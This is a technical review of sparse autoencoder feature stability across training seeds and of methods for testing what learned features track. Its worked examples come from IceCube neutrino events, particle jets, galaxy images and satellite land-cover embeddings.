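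Similar directions do not guarantee similar activations. In the toy example, the embedding (0, 0, 0.8) could be written as 0.8 of C or as a mixture of B and E, so two encoders could share one dictionary and still activate different features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen without any loss of reconstruction accuracy. They also measured it on Pythia-160M, using dictionaries that allow 40 active features per token. Matched directions from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.81, but for a given token, two dictionaries had only about 23 of their 40 active features in common, or 40 per cent of all the features active in either.

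### Stable and unstable features

Training with two seeds shows only whether a feature returned once. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features returned in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent returned in at most 5 per cent.

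Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features made the reconstruction much worse than removing four times as many unstable ones. They used this ratio because unstable features are active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Unstable features also tended to track fragments of spelling, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often tracked phrases and broader meanings. This suggests that stable features are better candidates for discovery, but a concept that occurs in few objects may look unstable because the training data contain few examples of it.

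The share of unstable features fell at first with more training, then levelled off near 8 per cent after ten billion tokens. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 improved the reconstruction but lowered the share of stable features from 62 to 50 per cent.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much steeper decline. They trained three autoencoders from different seeds, each with 8,192 features, on the small model Pythia-70m for a billion tokens. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other autoencoders.

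| Active features (*k*) | Features active often enough to study | Stable, of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Only about 16 per cent of the active features in the last row were stable, so the collapse is not explained by the fact that most features in that row were never active. When *k* is 256, the first section's condition for a unique code would require any 512 directions in the dictionary to be independent, which is the most that embeddings of 512 numbers allow. This may partly explain the collapse, although Lim and colleagues do not test it.

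Their main aim was to predict a feature's stability without more training runs. They fitted a simple classifier to six statistics from a single dictionary, including how often a feature is active and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. It separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for frequency alone. Crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary, was the best single statistic, with an AUROC of 0.816.

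Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues, who had expected every run to find the isolated directions. Because a crowded feature might pass the 0.7 threshold for matching directions by pairing with a neighbour of its true counterpart, they also compared activations. In this model, features that passed the threshold responded to the same tokens as their matches, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation.

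A classifier fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than chance, but reached 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own ranges. The scores leave out features that matched in only one of the other two dictionaries, which are presumably the hardest to classify. Someone with a single dictionary of galaxy features could try the same ranking, but nobody has shown that it works on images.

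### Unstable features in a stable subspace

An unstable feature may still reflect a property that every run finds. Suppose an embedding encodes the angle at which a galaxy lies on the sky as a position on a circle in a plane. The galaxy's angle repeats after 180 degrees, so angles on the circle are twice those on the sky. One dictionary might cover the circle with features for galaxies at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and another with features for 30, 90 and 150. The nearest features of the two dictionaries are then 60 degrees apart in the plane, which gives a similarity of 0.5. No feature passes the threshold, though both dictionaries represent the galaxy's angle equally well.

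Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 returned in nearly every run. Features from the plane returned in only about a quarter of the runs, although the dictionaries recovered the region those directions share.

In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run likewise occupied much the same subspace as those of another. But that subspace is large, taking up about 60 per cent of the full space by a measure of effective dimension, compared with 80 per cent for the stable features. A researcher who knows only that an unstable feature lies somewhere in it still does not know what the feature tracks. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises in this way. A smaller subspace would be more useful, because a researcher could fit a probe to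 it and test it against a measured quantity without choosing one dictionary's version.

### Attempts to make dictionaries stable

Several groups have changed the training to try to make more features return. The simplest change is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. On Pythia-70M, the share of live features that passed the strict rule rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

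In the setting Jedryszek and Crook studied most closely, the penalty switched off all but 1,699 of 16,384 features. The proportion of shared features rose from 2 to 35 per cent, but their number only rose from about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary dictionary of that size to compare. The penalty might also switch off the features that a search for rare concepts needs.

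They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0 per cent of trials with the penalty, up from 6.3 per cent without it. These rates include only features for which a language model could write a valid description. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, but 115 of 300 lacked one with it. If every trial of those 115 counted as a failure, the success rate with the penalty would be 8 per cent.

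Archetypal autoencoders restrict the directions themselves. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a weighted average of real embeddings, with weights that are never negative and add up to one:

$$d_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i, \qquad w_{ji}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_{ji}=1 .$$

An ordinary dictionary can place a direction anywhere, including where no data lie. On DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, ordinary top-*k* dictionaries trained from different seeds had an average matched similarity of about 0.5. Fel and colleagues interpreted this as roughly half the concepts returning, but the average would be the same if every feature's match had a similarity of 0.5, in which case none would pass 0.7. Archetypal dictionaries were about as stable as those from older methods. The strict version keeps every direction within the data, which limits what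 the dictionary can represent. A relaxed version, which lets directions lie slightly outside the data, reconstructed the embeddings as well as standard autoencoders did.

Nelson and colleagues first allowed negative activations, so that one direction can represent both a property and its opposite. They then added a penalty that keeps directions that are active together nearly perpendicular. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. The table gives the reconstruction error, followed by the overlap between the active features from two training runs with different seeds.

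| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard top-*k* | 0.447 / 0.113 | 0.166 / 0.398 | 0.217 / 0.519 |
| Negative activations | 0.318 / 0.487 | 0.177 / 0.631 | 0.235 / 0.524 |
| With right-angle penalty | 0.318 / 0.487 | 0.179 / 0.526 | 0.237 / 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.001 / 0.997 | 0.148 / 0.375 | 0.191 / 0.356 |

The full method is nearly perfect on synthetic data. On real embeddings, it has the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions but the least stable activations, less stable even than the standard version's. The versions that improved stability reconstructed the embeddings slightly less well. Choosing among the four by reconstruction error would select the version whose features are least likely to return.

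Gerasimov and colleagues avoided that trade-off by pooling features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the features that returned most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires training several dictionaries first, which takes little compute for a few hundred thousand galaxies but a considerable amount for a large language model.

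The baselines in these studies differ too much to compare their percentages directly. When training without the weight penalty, Jedryszek and Crook found matching directions for under 10 per cent of features in layer 3 of one model, while Lim and colleagues found them for 64 per cent in the same model. For DINOv2, Nelson and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.84, while Fel and colleagues report 0.5. The dictionaries differ in size and training, so a stability figure depends on the training recipe as well as the data.

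### Stable artefacts

Repeated training can expose some artefacts. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the features still scored well, but the share of features that returned when dictionary training was repeated fell sharply. A researcher who relied only on the descriptions could have mistaken noise for concepts.

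Repeating the training does not rule out artefacts in the embeddings, because all these experiments retrain only the sparse autoencoder and leave the foundation model unchanged. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues also kept the order of the data the same. If a telescope's reflections have left a strong pattern in the embeddings, every run is likely to find it. Features that track image faults, like many of those from Wu and Walmsley's masked autoencoder, may well be among the most stable.

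Archetypal dictionaries can still learn concepts that come from the camera rather than the scene, because the embedding of a blurred photograph is a real embedding too. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one to extract 32,000 concepts from DINOv2. Hundreds of them were active only on the model's register tokens, which are extra slots that hold information about the image as a whole. These included motion blur, wide-angle distortion and depth of field.

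A stronger test would change the foundation model as well. *Gestalt* (Smith and Sourav, 2026) combined 22 image models from eight families, most of them never trained on galaxies. It embedded each galaxy with every model, rescaled each embedding so that all its components had a variance of 1, joined the 22 embeddings together and kept the 1,024 directions with the most variance. This favours patterns the models share. A pattern that appears in only one rescaled embedding has a variance of 1, but one that appears in all 22 has a variance of 22 along the direction that combines them.

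The combined embedding predicted galaxy properties better than any single model on 19 of 21 measures. For example, on images from the Subaru telescope's Hyper Suprime-Cam, it explained 52 per cent of the variance in redshift, which astronomers use to measure distance, compared with 45 per cent for the best single model. So agreement between models carries physical information.

It also carries information about the instrument, as Smith and Sourav acknowledge. For each survey, all 22 models received the same picture of each galaxy, with the same noise and blur. Any image fault that most of the models encode will gain variance in the combination, just as a spiral arm does.

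Smith and Sourav's own results include a case of this kind. They fitted one probe for redshift and another for stellar mass. In the Subaru images, the two probes' directions pointed somewhat apart in every individual model, with a negative cosine similarity. In the combined embedding the similarity became positive, as they had expected from astrophysics. But the main reason to expect this is that at great distances a survey can detect only the brighter, generally more massive galaxies, so the relation largely reflects which galaxies the telescope could see.

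Smith and Sourav also fitted the combination on three image collections and tested it on a fourth, where it still worked well. A fault specific to one camera would be unlikely to help with another camera's images. But every survey with a brightness limit misses faint, distant galaxies. To separate this effect from a real link between mass and distance, researchers would have to restrict the sample to galaxies bright enough to detect at every distance in the sample.

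## Neutrino events: ruling out correlated nuisances

Matching is a more general way to rule out nuisance variables. It compares objects that differ in the claimed concept but have similar values of those variables. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) builds a longer protocol around matching and applies it to PolarBERT, a model of events in the IceCube neutrino detector.

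### What the detector records

Neutrinos have no electric charge and almost no mass, so they rarely leave a trace. IceCube detects them with 5,160 light sensors attached to 86 vertical cables, called strings, in a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. As IceCube's *Detector* page explains, a neutrino that interacts with the ice produces charged particles, which emit light because they travel faster than light does in ice. The pattern of light across the sensors gives the neutrino's direction and energy.

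The detector stores each event as a list of pulses, each a burst of light at one sensor. *Public Kaggle Competition "IceCube – Neutrinos in Deep Ice"* (IceCube Collaboration, 2023) describes a pulse's charge as the number of electrons the light knocked loose in the sensor. The event's total charge, summed over all its pulses, measures how bright the event was.

Some pulses come from light produced by radioactive decays in the sensors' glass housings, not by neutrinos. This noise usually appears at one sensor at a time, so the detector checks whether a neighbouring sensor on the same string recorded a signal within a microsecond. If none did, the detector keeps only a short record of the pulse, and the public data mark it as auxiliary. Auxiliary pulses are more likely to be noise, according to Bukhari, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *IceCube*, but faint light from a real neutrino can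 also reach only one sensor.

*PolarBERT* (Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy, 2024) introduced the model. It first learned to predict each event's total charge and which sensors had recorded the pulses hidden from it. It then learned to estimate the neutrino's direction. The model condenses each event into an embedding of 256 numbers, which a small network called an output head converts into a direction.

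PolarBERT receives the auxiliary flag with every pulse and was trained to predict total charge, so features that track these two quantities are expected. Physicists learn nothing new about neutrinos from them. They are still useful for testing a protocol, because anyone can calculate both from the list of pulses and check what a feature tracks.

### Five separate sets of events

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues divided one million simulated events, whose true directions are known, into five non-overlapping sets.

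| Share of events | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 75% | Training the sparse autoencoder |
| 10% | Choosing its settings |
| 7% | Ranking candidate features |
| 6% | Retesting the candidates |
| 2% | Ablating features and changing their activations |

The third and fourth sets are separate because the best feature's score in any search is partly due to luck. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues describe the same problem in brain imaging in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. Noise affects which data researchers select, which distorts estimates made from those data.

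The dictionary had 1,024 features, with 16 active per event on average. The team chose its size and sparsity by how well it reconstructed the embeddings, how well it preserved the predicted directions and how many features never became active. Unlike Beattie and colleagues, they used no concept labels for this choice. The dictionary accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variance in the embeddings. Replacing an embedding with its reconstruction changed the predicted direction by 0.65 degrees on average.

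The team then defined a clean event as one in which auxiliary pulses make up less than 5 per cent of both the pulses and the charge. In an auxiliary-dominated event, they make up most of both. A feature became a primary candidate if it separated the two classes with an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the ranking set and passed the matching tests. The team fixed the rules before each evaluation and did not adjust a candidate before retesting it.

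The best feature for clean events had an AUROC of 0.913 on the ranking set and 0.911 on the retest, so luck contributed almost nothing, as expected from the sample size. With 1,000 events in each class, for example, the AUROC of an unrelated feature has a standard error of about 0.013, and the best of 1,024 such features would reach only about 0.54. A correlated nuisance is a more serious threat because it can produce a high AUROC in a sample of any size and, like the fibre bias in Wu's metallicity features, would survive a retest on new data from the same source.

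### How matching works

Auxiliary-dominated events in this sample also tend to be dim, so a feature that tracks brightness will seem to track cleanness too. The following invented feature is active on 80 per cent of bright events and 10 per cent of dim ones, whatever kind of pulses they contain.

| | Clean events | Active on | Auxiliary-dominated events | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
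| Dim | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 100 | 24 |

The feature is active on 66 per cent of the clean events and 24 per cent of the auxiliary-dominated ones. Because the feature is either on or off, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, or 0.71. To match on brightness, a researcher keeps 20 bright and 20 dim events from each class. The feature is then active on 18 of the 40 events in each class, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

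Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues matched on five nuisance variables: the number of pulses, the total charge, the number of non-auxiliary pulses, and the two angles that give the neutrino's true direction. One rejected feature behaved much like the invented one. Clean events were 15 times as common among the 1 per cent of events that activated it most strongly as in the whole sample, so the feature would have looked convincing to someone who examined only those events. Matching lowered the feature's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51.

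The best clean feature did much better. Its AUROC on the retest fell from 0.91 to 0.79 under the strictest matching, so brightness and the other variables explain only part of its score. It also separated bright clean events from dim clean ones with an AUROC of 0.82. Because it tracks both brightness and cleanness, the team named it the bright-clean feature. A feature for auxiliary-dominated events scored 0.84 before matching and 0.85 after.

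The team could not run the full test on the auxiliary feature, however, because events cannot be matched on variables that together define the concept being tested. Two events with the same number of pulses and the same number of non-auxiliary pulses must have the same auxiliary fraction, so a clean event can never exactly match an auxiliary-dominated one on both counts. When the team included the non-auxiliary count in the matching for this feature, they found no usable pairs, so the feature passed only the remaining checks. The same arithmetic applies to the bright-clean feature, so its 0.79 must come from looser or partial matching.

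The slight rise in the auxiliary feature's score should not count in its favour. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested matching on the task of predicting a person's sex from a brain scan. Men's brains are about 15 per cent larger on average, so the researchers selected men and women with similar brain sizes. This made the scores too high because it tended to remove people who were hard to classify. In the IceCube study, the AUROC of a weaker clean feature rose from 0.69 to 0.84 after matching. This may have happened for a similar reason, or because a nuisance variable had been hiding part of the relation.

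Matching also controls only for the five listed variables. These do not include the neutrino's energy or how close it came to a string, either of which could affect how many neighbouring sensors detect light at the same time. In real data the true direction would also be unknown, so researchers would have to match on an estimate of it.

The team therefore also altered the events and computed new embeddings. Adding artificial auxiliary pulses raised the auxiliary feature's activation and lowered the bright-clean feature's. Deleting pulses at random also lowered the bright-clean feature's activation. Each altered event was compared with its original, so differences between neutrinos can't explain these changes. But an added pulse also changes the pulse count and the total charge, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of the auxiliary flag.

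### Replication with four seeds

The team trained three more dictionaries from different seeds and looked in each for features that respond to the same kind of event. The table gives the AUROC on the retest set, followed by the lowest AUROC after matching.

| Feature | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean | 0.911 / 0.787 | 0.874 / 0.740 | 0.912 / 0.781 | 0.996 / 0.987 |
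| Weaker clean | 0.694 / 0.837 | 0.744 / 0.697 | 0.691 / 0.836 | 0.679 / 0.831 |
| Auxiliary | 0.840 / 0.854 | 0.748 / 0.715 | none | 0.753 / 0.731 |

The bright-clean feature passed every matching test in three of the four seeds and missed the 0.75 threshold by about 0.01 in the other. A counterpart also passed in every dictionary the team trained with a different size or sparsity. The auxiliary feature passed every test only in the first seed, which produced the reference dictionary behind most of the team's reported results. A study using only that seed would have presented the two features as equally secure.

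Cleanness appeared more consistently across seeds than any single feature did. The team divided events into ten bins by auxiliary fraction and looked for features whose average activation rose or fell steadily across the bins. In the first dictionary, 194 features fell and 135 rose, and every seed had more than 100 of each. Most of these trends were too weak to classify individual events. The tenth component from principal component analysis (PCA) showed the same pattern. It separated clean events less well than the bright-clean feature (0.73 after matching) and separated auxiliary-dominated events about as well as the auxiliary feature. PCA, an older method, could therefore recover much of what the autoencoder found, though it put both properties on one axis.

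### Candidates that failed

The team also searched for patterns without naming a concept first, which is closer to how someone would look for a discovery. They found 207 features whose average activation rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's angle from the vertical. Of the 91 features active often enough to test for horizontal direction, 61 varied with it, and 52 of those favoured one broad side of the detector. None had the sixfold pattern that the hexagonal layout of the strings would produce.

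No direction-dependent feature passed the matching tests. The team suspects that the horizontal pattern reflects an uneven distribution of events in the sample. But the neutrino's direction is one of the five nuisance variables, and a feature that tracks direction could not pass a test that matches on direction. The team does not say how it changed the list of nuisance variables for these candidates, so their failure is hard to interpret.

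The shape of an event gave a different result. Some neutrinos leave a long track of light, and others a compact burst. The dataset does not label the two types, so the team calculated stand-ins from the pulses, such as how closely the light follows a straight line. A probe using the whole embedding explained 52 per cent of the variance in straightness. The best single feature explained 12 per cent, and it took 128 features to get within a tenth of the result from all 1,024. A search that examines features one by one would therefore miss this information, even though the embedding holds it.

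The choice of layer also matters. No feature in the embedding that the output head uses tracked the depth of an event in the ice. A dictionary trained on an earlier layer had a feature that did, with an AUROC of 0.986, and matching barely changed that score.

### Whether the filter is too strict

A filter this strict can reject real concepts, particularly rare ones. A feature that is active on a third of all auxiliary-dominated events and never on a clean one has an AUROC of only 0.67, below the threshold of 0.75, even though it might mark a distinct subtype perfectly. One rejected feature fits this description fairly well. It was active on 2.4 per cent of all events, and auxiliary-dominated events were 19 times as common among its strongest activations as in the sample. Matching lowered its AUROC only from 0.66 to 0.64.

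Nobody knows whether that feature marks a real subtype, but it is a reasonable place to look for one. The AUROC threshold is suited to testing whether a feature represents a whole class. For finding subtypes, it would make more sense to measure what share of the events that activate a feature belong to the class, and to check whether those events have something else in common.

An even stricter test left no features. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, studied a network that sorts jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, into ten types. They required each feature to affect the network's output, track a known physical quantity and reappear in a dictionary trained from another seed. They also trained dictionaries on an untrained network and on shuffled data to see how often meaningless features pass.

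| Requirement, added in turn | Features left |
|---|---|
| Active often enough to test | 12,211 |
| Affects the output | 917 |
| Tracks a known quantity | 259 |
| Returns in another seed | 37 |
| Belongs to a dictionary that replicates better than the controls | 16 |
| Passes after correction for the number of tests | 0 |

Judging by the shuffled data, only about 45 of the 917 features would have passed the first test by chance. Most of the features probably affect the output, but the test does not identify which ones. Reappearing with another seed was the hardest requirement to meet, and training on five times as many jets hardly helped.

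Neeraj and Sarkar then tested groups of features. Removing every feature that tracked a jet's mass lowered the network's accuracy by 0.04 to 0.09, compared with 0.005 to 0.017 for random groups that contributed as much to the reconstruction. This held in all nine dictionaries, even though at most 15 per cent of a group's features had a close counterpart in another seed's group. The network therefore relies on jet mass, and a filter that kept only individual features that recur across seeds would have missed this.

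Testing groups of features helps less with unknown concepts, because someone has to name the quantity before collecting the features that track it. For a concept without a name, there is often only a single feature to test. The strict filter is a reasonable standard for claiming that a feature represents something, but the features it rejects remain untested ideas.

### Information the model holds but does not use

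A feature that passes every test may still play no part in the model's predictions. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues checked for this on the last of their five sets. They ablated a feature and passed the resulting reconstruction to the output head. They also tested what they call writing, in which they gave a feature the value it would have in the opposite class of event.

Removing the bright-clean feature raised the error in the predicted neutrino direction by 0.034 degrees. Removing unrelated features that are active about as often raised it by 0.024 degrees. Replacing the activations in auxiliary-dominated events with those from clean events had no more effect than the controls. Removing all 194 features that fall with the auxiliary fraction changed the error by 0.02 degrees. In one other seed, removing the corresponding group changed the error by about 10 degrees, but that group included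 a feature that the reconstruction depended on.

For scale, the team notes that replacing the entire embedding with an average one moves the prediction by 56 degrees. The 0.034 degrees is a change in the prediction's error, so the two figures are not directly comparable. With a median error of 51 degrees, a prediction could move noticeably without getting worse on average. The more relevant result is the team's report that the predicted directions also stayed essentially the same.

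One feature did strongly affect the predicted direction. It is active on about 41 per cent of events, and its average activation rises with total charge. But it separates individual bright and dim events barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53), and it failed the matching tests. Removing it raised the error by 15.0 degrees on bright clean events and 10.9 degrees on dim clean ones. Increasing its activation also made the predictions worse, so the output head does not use it as a measure of brightness. Any large change to this feature probably produces an embedding unlike those the head was trained on.

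The team also trained dictionaries to preserve the predicted directions. In two of them, 16 and 11 features affected the prediction, and none of these features matched any quantity the team tested, including charge, depth and event shape. Ablation cannot show whether they represent physical properties that nobody has named or are steps in the network's calculation with no counterpart in the ice.

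### A second output head

PolarBERT's embedding may contain brightness and cleanness because the model was first trained to predict total charge. Before it was trained to estimate directions, a probe could recover 99.7 per cent of the variance in total charge from the embedding. Afterwards, the probe could still recover 96.0 per cent, although estimating directions hardly requires this information.

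Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output head on the same embeddings to predict the size of the direction error, which should depend on how bright and clean an event is. For this head, removing the bright-clean feature multiplied the predicted error plus one degree by about 1.36, and by 1.21 to 1.84 across the four seeds. Removing the 135 features that rise with the auxiliary fraction slightly lowered the predicted error, as one would expect if those features indicate noisier events.

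Keeping the 20 per cent of events for which the new head predicts the lowest error reduces the median direction error from 51 degrees to 3.2 degrees, whereas keeping the brightest 20 per cent reduces it only to 20 degrees. A linear probe on the whole embedding achieves 3.4 degrees, so the improvement does not come from the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features partly explain why the head predicts lower errors for some events than for others.

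One head therefore uses a feature that another head does not, even though both read the same embedding. "Encoded" means that a feature or probe can recover the information, while "used" means that changing the information alters a particular output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts a 2021 argument by Elazar and colleagues that a successful probe gives no evidence of use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Altering some parts of the network changed the answer, even though probes could recover little of the count from those parts.

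### Use and physical reality

Whether a feature tracks a property of the world is also separate from whether the model uses it. The depth feature in the earlier layer tracks real position in the ice, but removing it changed the direction error by less than 0.01 degrees. Information about depth can reach the output by other routes, so the model may not depend on this copy. A physicist could still use the feature to find events at a given depth.

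The bright-clean feature, in contrast, describes the recording more than the neutrino. Total charge depends on the neutrino's energy, but also on the ice and on how close the light came to the sensors. Whether a pulse is auxiliary depends on the spacing of the sensors and the one-microsecond rule, so a detector with a different layout could record the same neutrino as less clean.

Neeraj and Sarkar found that several features in their jet network were active mainly on muons, heavier relatives of the electron, although the network receives no labels for particle types. Muons in jets often carry a lot of momentum and have few neighbours, so the features might have tracked those properties instead. To check, Neeraj and Sarkar weighted the other particles so that their mix of momentum rank and isolation matched that of the muons. One of the features was still active on 33 per cent of muons, compared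 with 10 per cent of electrons and 5 per cent of charged hadrons, which are made of quarks.

The source was probably the simulation's own records. Each particle's energy and momentum together determine its mass, and the simulation had calculated the energies using the exact mass of the particle it had created. Setting all the masses to zero lowered the network's accuracy from 0.746 to about 0.640, so the network depends on them. Finding this required checking how the simulation produced its numbers. Matching on momentum and isolation could not have revealed it, because muons and other particles differ in mass.

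## Land cover: cross-tabulating features with climate and biome maps

On land, location is the hardest nuisance variable to remove. Rainfall, soil, tree species and farming all vary by region, so a feature that only marks a region will partly match maps of all of them. Benson and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched satellite embeddings for sub-types of coarse land-cover classes such as "forest", which many global maps do not subdivide.

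The team decomposed two sets of pixel embeddings for 2024. AlphaEarth describes each pixel with 64 numbers, which also depend on the surrounding pixels. Tessera computes 128 numbers for each pixel from only that pixel's radar and optical readings over the year. They sampled 210,000 patches of land, each 640 metres square, and kept almost 100,000 for testing. To look for sub-types, they used a Matryoshka dictionary trained on AlphaEarth. It has 1,024 features, about 16 of which are active on a typical pixel.

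### Cross-tabulation and enrichment

To find out what a feature might track, the team averaged its activation over each test patch and took the 2,000 patches with the highest averages. They then looked up each patch in a published map and counted the patches in each class. One of the maps shows Köppen-Geiger climate zones, which divide the land by temperature and rainfall. For feature 139, the percentages in the paper imply roughly these counts:

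| | Tropical rainforest climate | Other climates | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 most active patches | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Remaining patches | 3,500 | 94,400 | 97,900 |
| All test patches | 5,100 | 94,800 | 99,900 |

Tropical rainforest climate accounts for 80 per cent of the most active patches. That figure means little without the base rate, the share of all test patches with this climate, which is 5.1 per cent. Enrichment (the paper calls it lift) is the first share divided by the second:

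$$\text{enrichment}=\frac{\text{share among the most active patches}}{\text{share among all patches}}=\frac{0.80}{0.051}\approx 15.6 .$$

Enrichment cannot exceed one divided by the base rate, so the maximum here is about 19.5. For a class that covers a quarter of all patches, the maximum is 4, so a common class can match a feature closely even if its enrichment is low.

The first column of the table instead gives the share of each class that is among the 2,000 most active patches. For the tropical rainforest climate, this share is 31 per cent. The maximum possible was 39 per cent, because the class contains 5,100 patches.

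### Three features for woody vegetation

Benson and colleagues picked three features by hand and compared each with maps of climate zones, biomes and potential natural vegetation (the plants that would grow in a place without human land use). The table gives the share of each feature's 2,000 patches that fall in the named class, with the enrichment in brackets.

| Feature | Climate | Biome | Potential natural vegetation |
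|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | Tropical rainforest: 80% (15.6) | Tropical moist broadleaf forest: 98% (6.7) | Evergreen broadleaf forest: 100% (5.5) |
| 124 | Hot semi-arid: 39% (6.3) | Tropical grassland, savanna and shrubland: 59% (3.7) | Shrubs: 69% (2.8) |
| 35 | Subarctic and continental: 91% (4.5) | Boreal forest: 55% (4.8) | Evergreen needleleaf forest: 65% (8.6) |

The features appear to divide woody vegetation into wet tropical forest, dry savanna and northern conifers, although the autoencoder was given no labels. Another 24 per cent of feature 124's patches have a tropical savanna climate, which is consistent with this division.

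However, the three maps provide less than three separate confirmations, because biomes largely follow climate and the map of potential vegetation is a model's prediction of something nobody can observe. The team also picked the best-matching classes after seeing the counts and did not correct for the number of classes they could have picked.

Training also built some agreement with climate into the embeddings. AlphaEarth was trained to reconstruct climate records, among other data, from its summary of each place. The released embeddings use only satellite images as input, but by then the network had learned which image patterns go with which climate. A feature that matches a climate zone may therefore have recovered part of the climate data used as a training target.

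### Spatial autocorrelation

The 2,000 patches can't be treated as independent draws from all test patches, because places near each other tend to be alike, a property called spatial autocorrelation. Once one patch in the central Amazon is on the list, its neighbours are likely to be on it too, and they almost certainly have the same climate. If we wrongly assumed independence, we would expect about 103 patches to have a tropical rainforest climate, with a standard deviation of about 10, and the actual count of 1,600 would appear to be about 150 standard deviations too high.

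Even weak dependence greatly reduces the amount of evidence. If every pair among $n$ observations has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With 2,000 patches and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about 10. Real correlations depend on distance, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the loss. Adding more pixels from the same forest would hardly help, because each new pixel mostly repeats what its neighbours have already shown.

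Benson and colleagues measured how far this dependence reaches. For pixels $s$ and $s'$ that lie a distance $h$ apart, the semivariance of a feature is half the average squared difference between its activations:

$$\gamma(h)=\tfrac12\,\operatorname{mean}\bigl[(z(s)-z(s'))^2\bigr].$$

The semivariance at a given distance, divided by the feature's variance, is near 0 when pixels that far apart have almost the same value and near 1 when they are unrelated. The correlation length is the distance at which this ratio first reaches 0.63, meaning the correlation has fallen to 0.37. The median correlation length was 1,240 kilometres for AlphaEarth's original dimensions and 20 to 33 kilometres for the sparse features.

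Most sparse features therefore vary over much shorter distances than the original dimensions do. But six features, which account for 40 per cent of the total squared activation, have directions close to the embedding's leading principal components, which vary mainly between regions. Feature 139 is one of these six, so it may mostly encode a patch's location.

### Random divisions of the forest

A fairer null must keep the geography and remove only the claimed relation. The team first divided the world's forest into sub-types. They took every test patch with trees on at least half its pixels and assigned it to whichever of up to six forest-related features was most active there, relative to that feature's usual level. For the null, they divided the same patches at random into groups of the same sizes, each forming a compact area on the map, and repeated this 50 times.

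The random groups contain no information about vegetation beyond spatial proximity, yet they matched the maps about as well as the features did. After correction for choosing the best of several sub-types, about one random division in seven did at least as well as the features on the potential vegetation map (*p* = 0.14), and nearly one in three did on the biome map (*p* = 0.31). Benson and colleagues expect the same result for climate maps, which are just as smooth, but report no *p*-value for them.

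The features may still track vegetation. Fifty random divisions are a coarse test, and a real sub-type whose borders follow a climate zone would be hard to distinguish from random compact areas. The test also has little bearing on feature 124, which responds more to shrubland than to forest. But the high shares in the table are no longer evidence of anything beyond geography, and Benson and colleagues do not claim to have recovered a classification of biomes.

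### A dictionary of random directions

Their second null tests the dictionary by using a frozen random decoder. They drew 1,024 random directions, froze them and trained only the encoder, which learned which directions to combine for each pixel. The directions contain nothing learned about land, so any score this decoder shares with a trained dictionary does not depend on learned directions.

One such score was the number of concepts, out of 20, that each feature matched. The median AlphaEarth dimension matched 12. In the trained Matryoshka dictionary, 88 per cent of the features matched at most one, as did 89 per cent of the features with random directions. The low counts are therefore not strong evidence that training separated the concepts.

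Sparsity explains both figures. A match requires an AUROC of 0.65, which for an on-off feature means being active on a share of pixels 30 percentage points higher inside a class than outside it, or the reverse. Only 16 of the 1,024 features are active at a time, so the average feature is active on just 1.6 per cent of pixels, and most features cannot match even one broad concept. In the trained dictionary, 80 per cent of features matched no concept and only 8 per cent matched exactly one.

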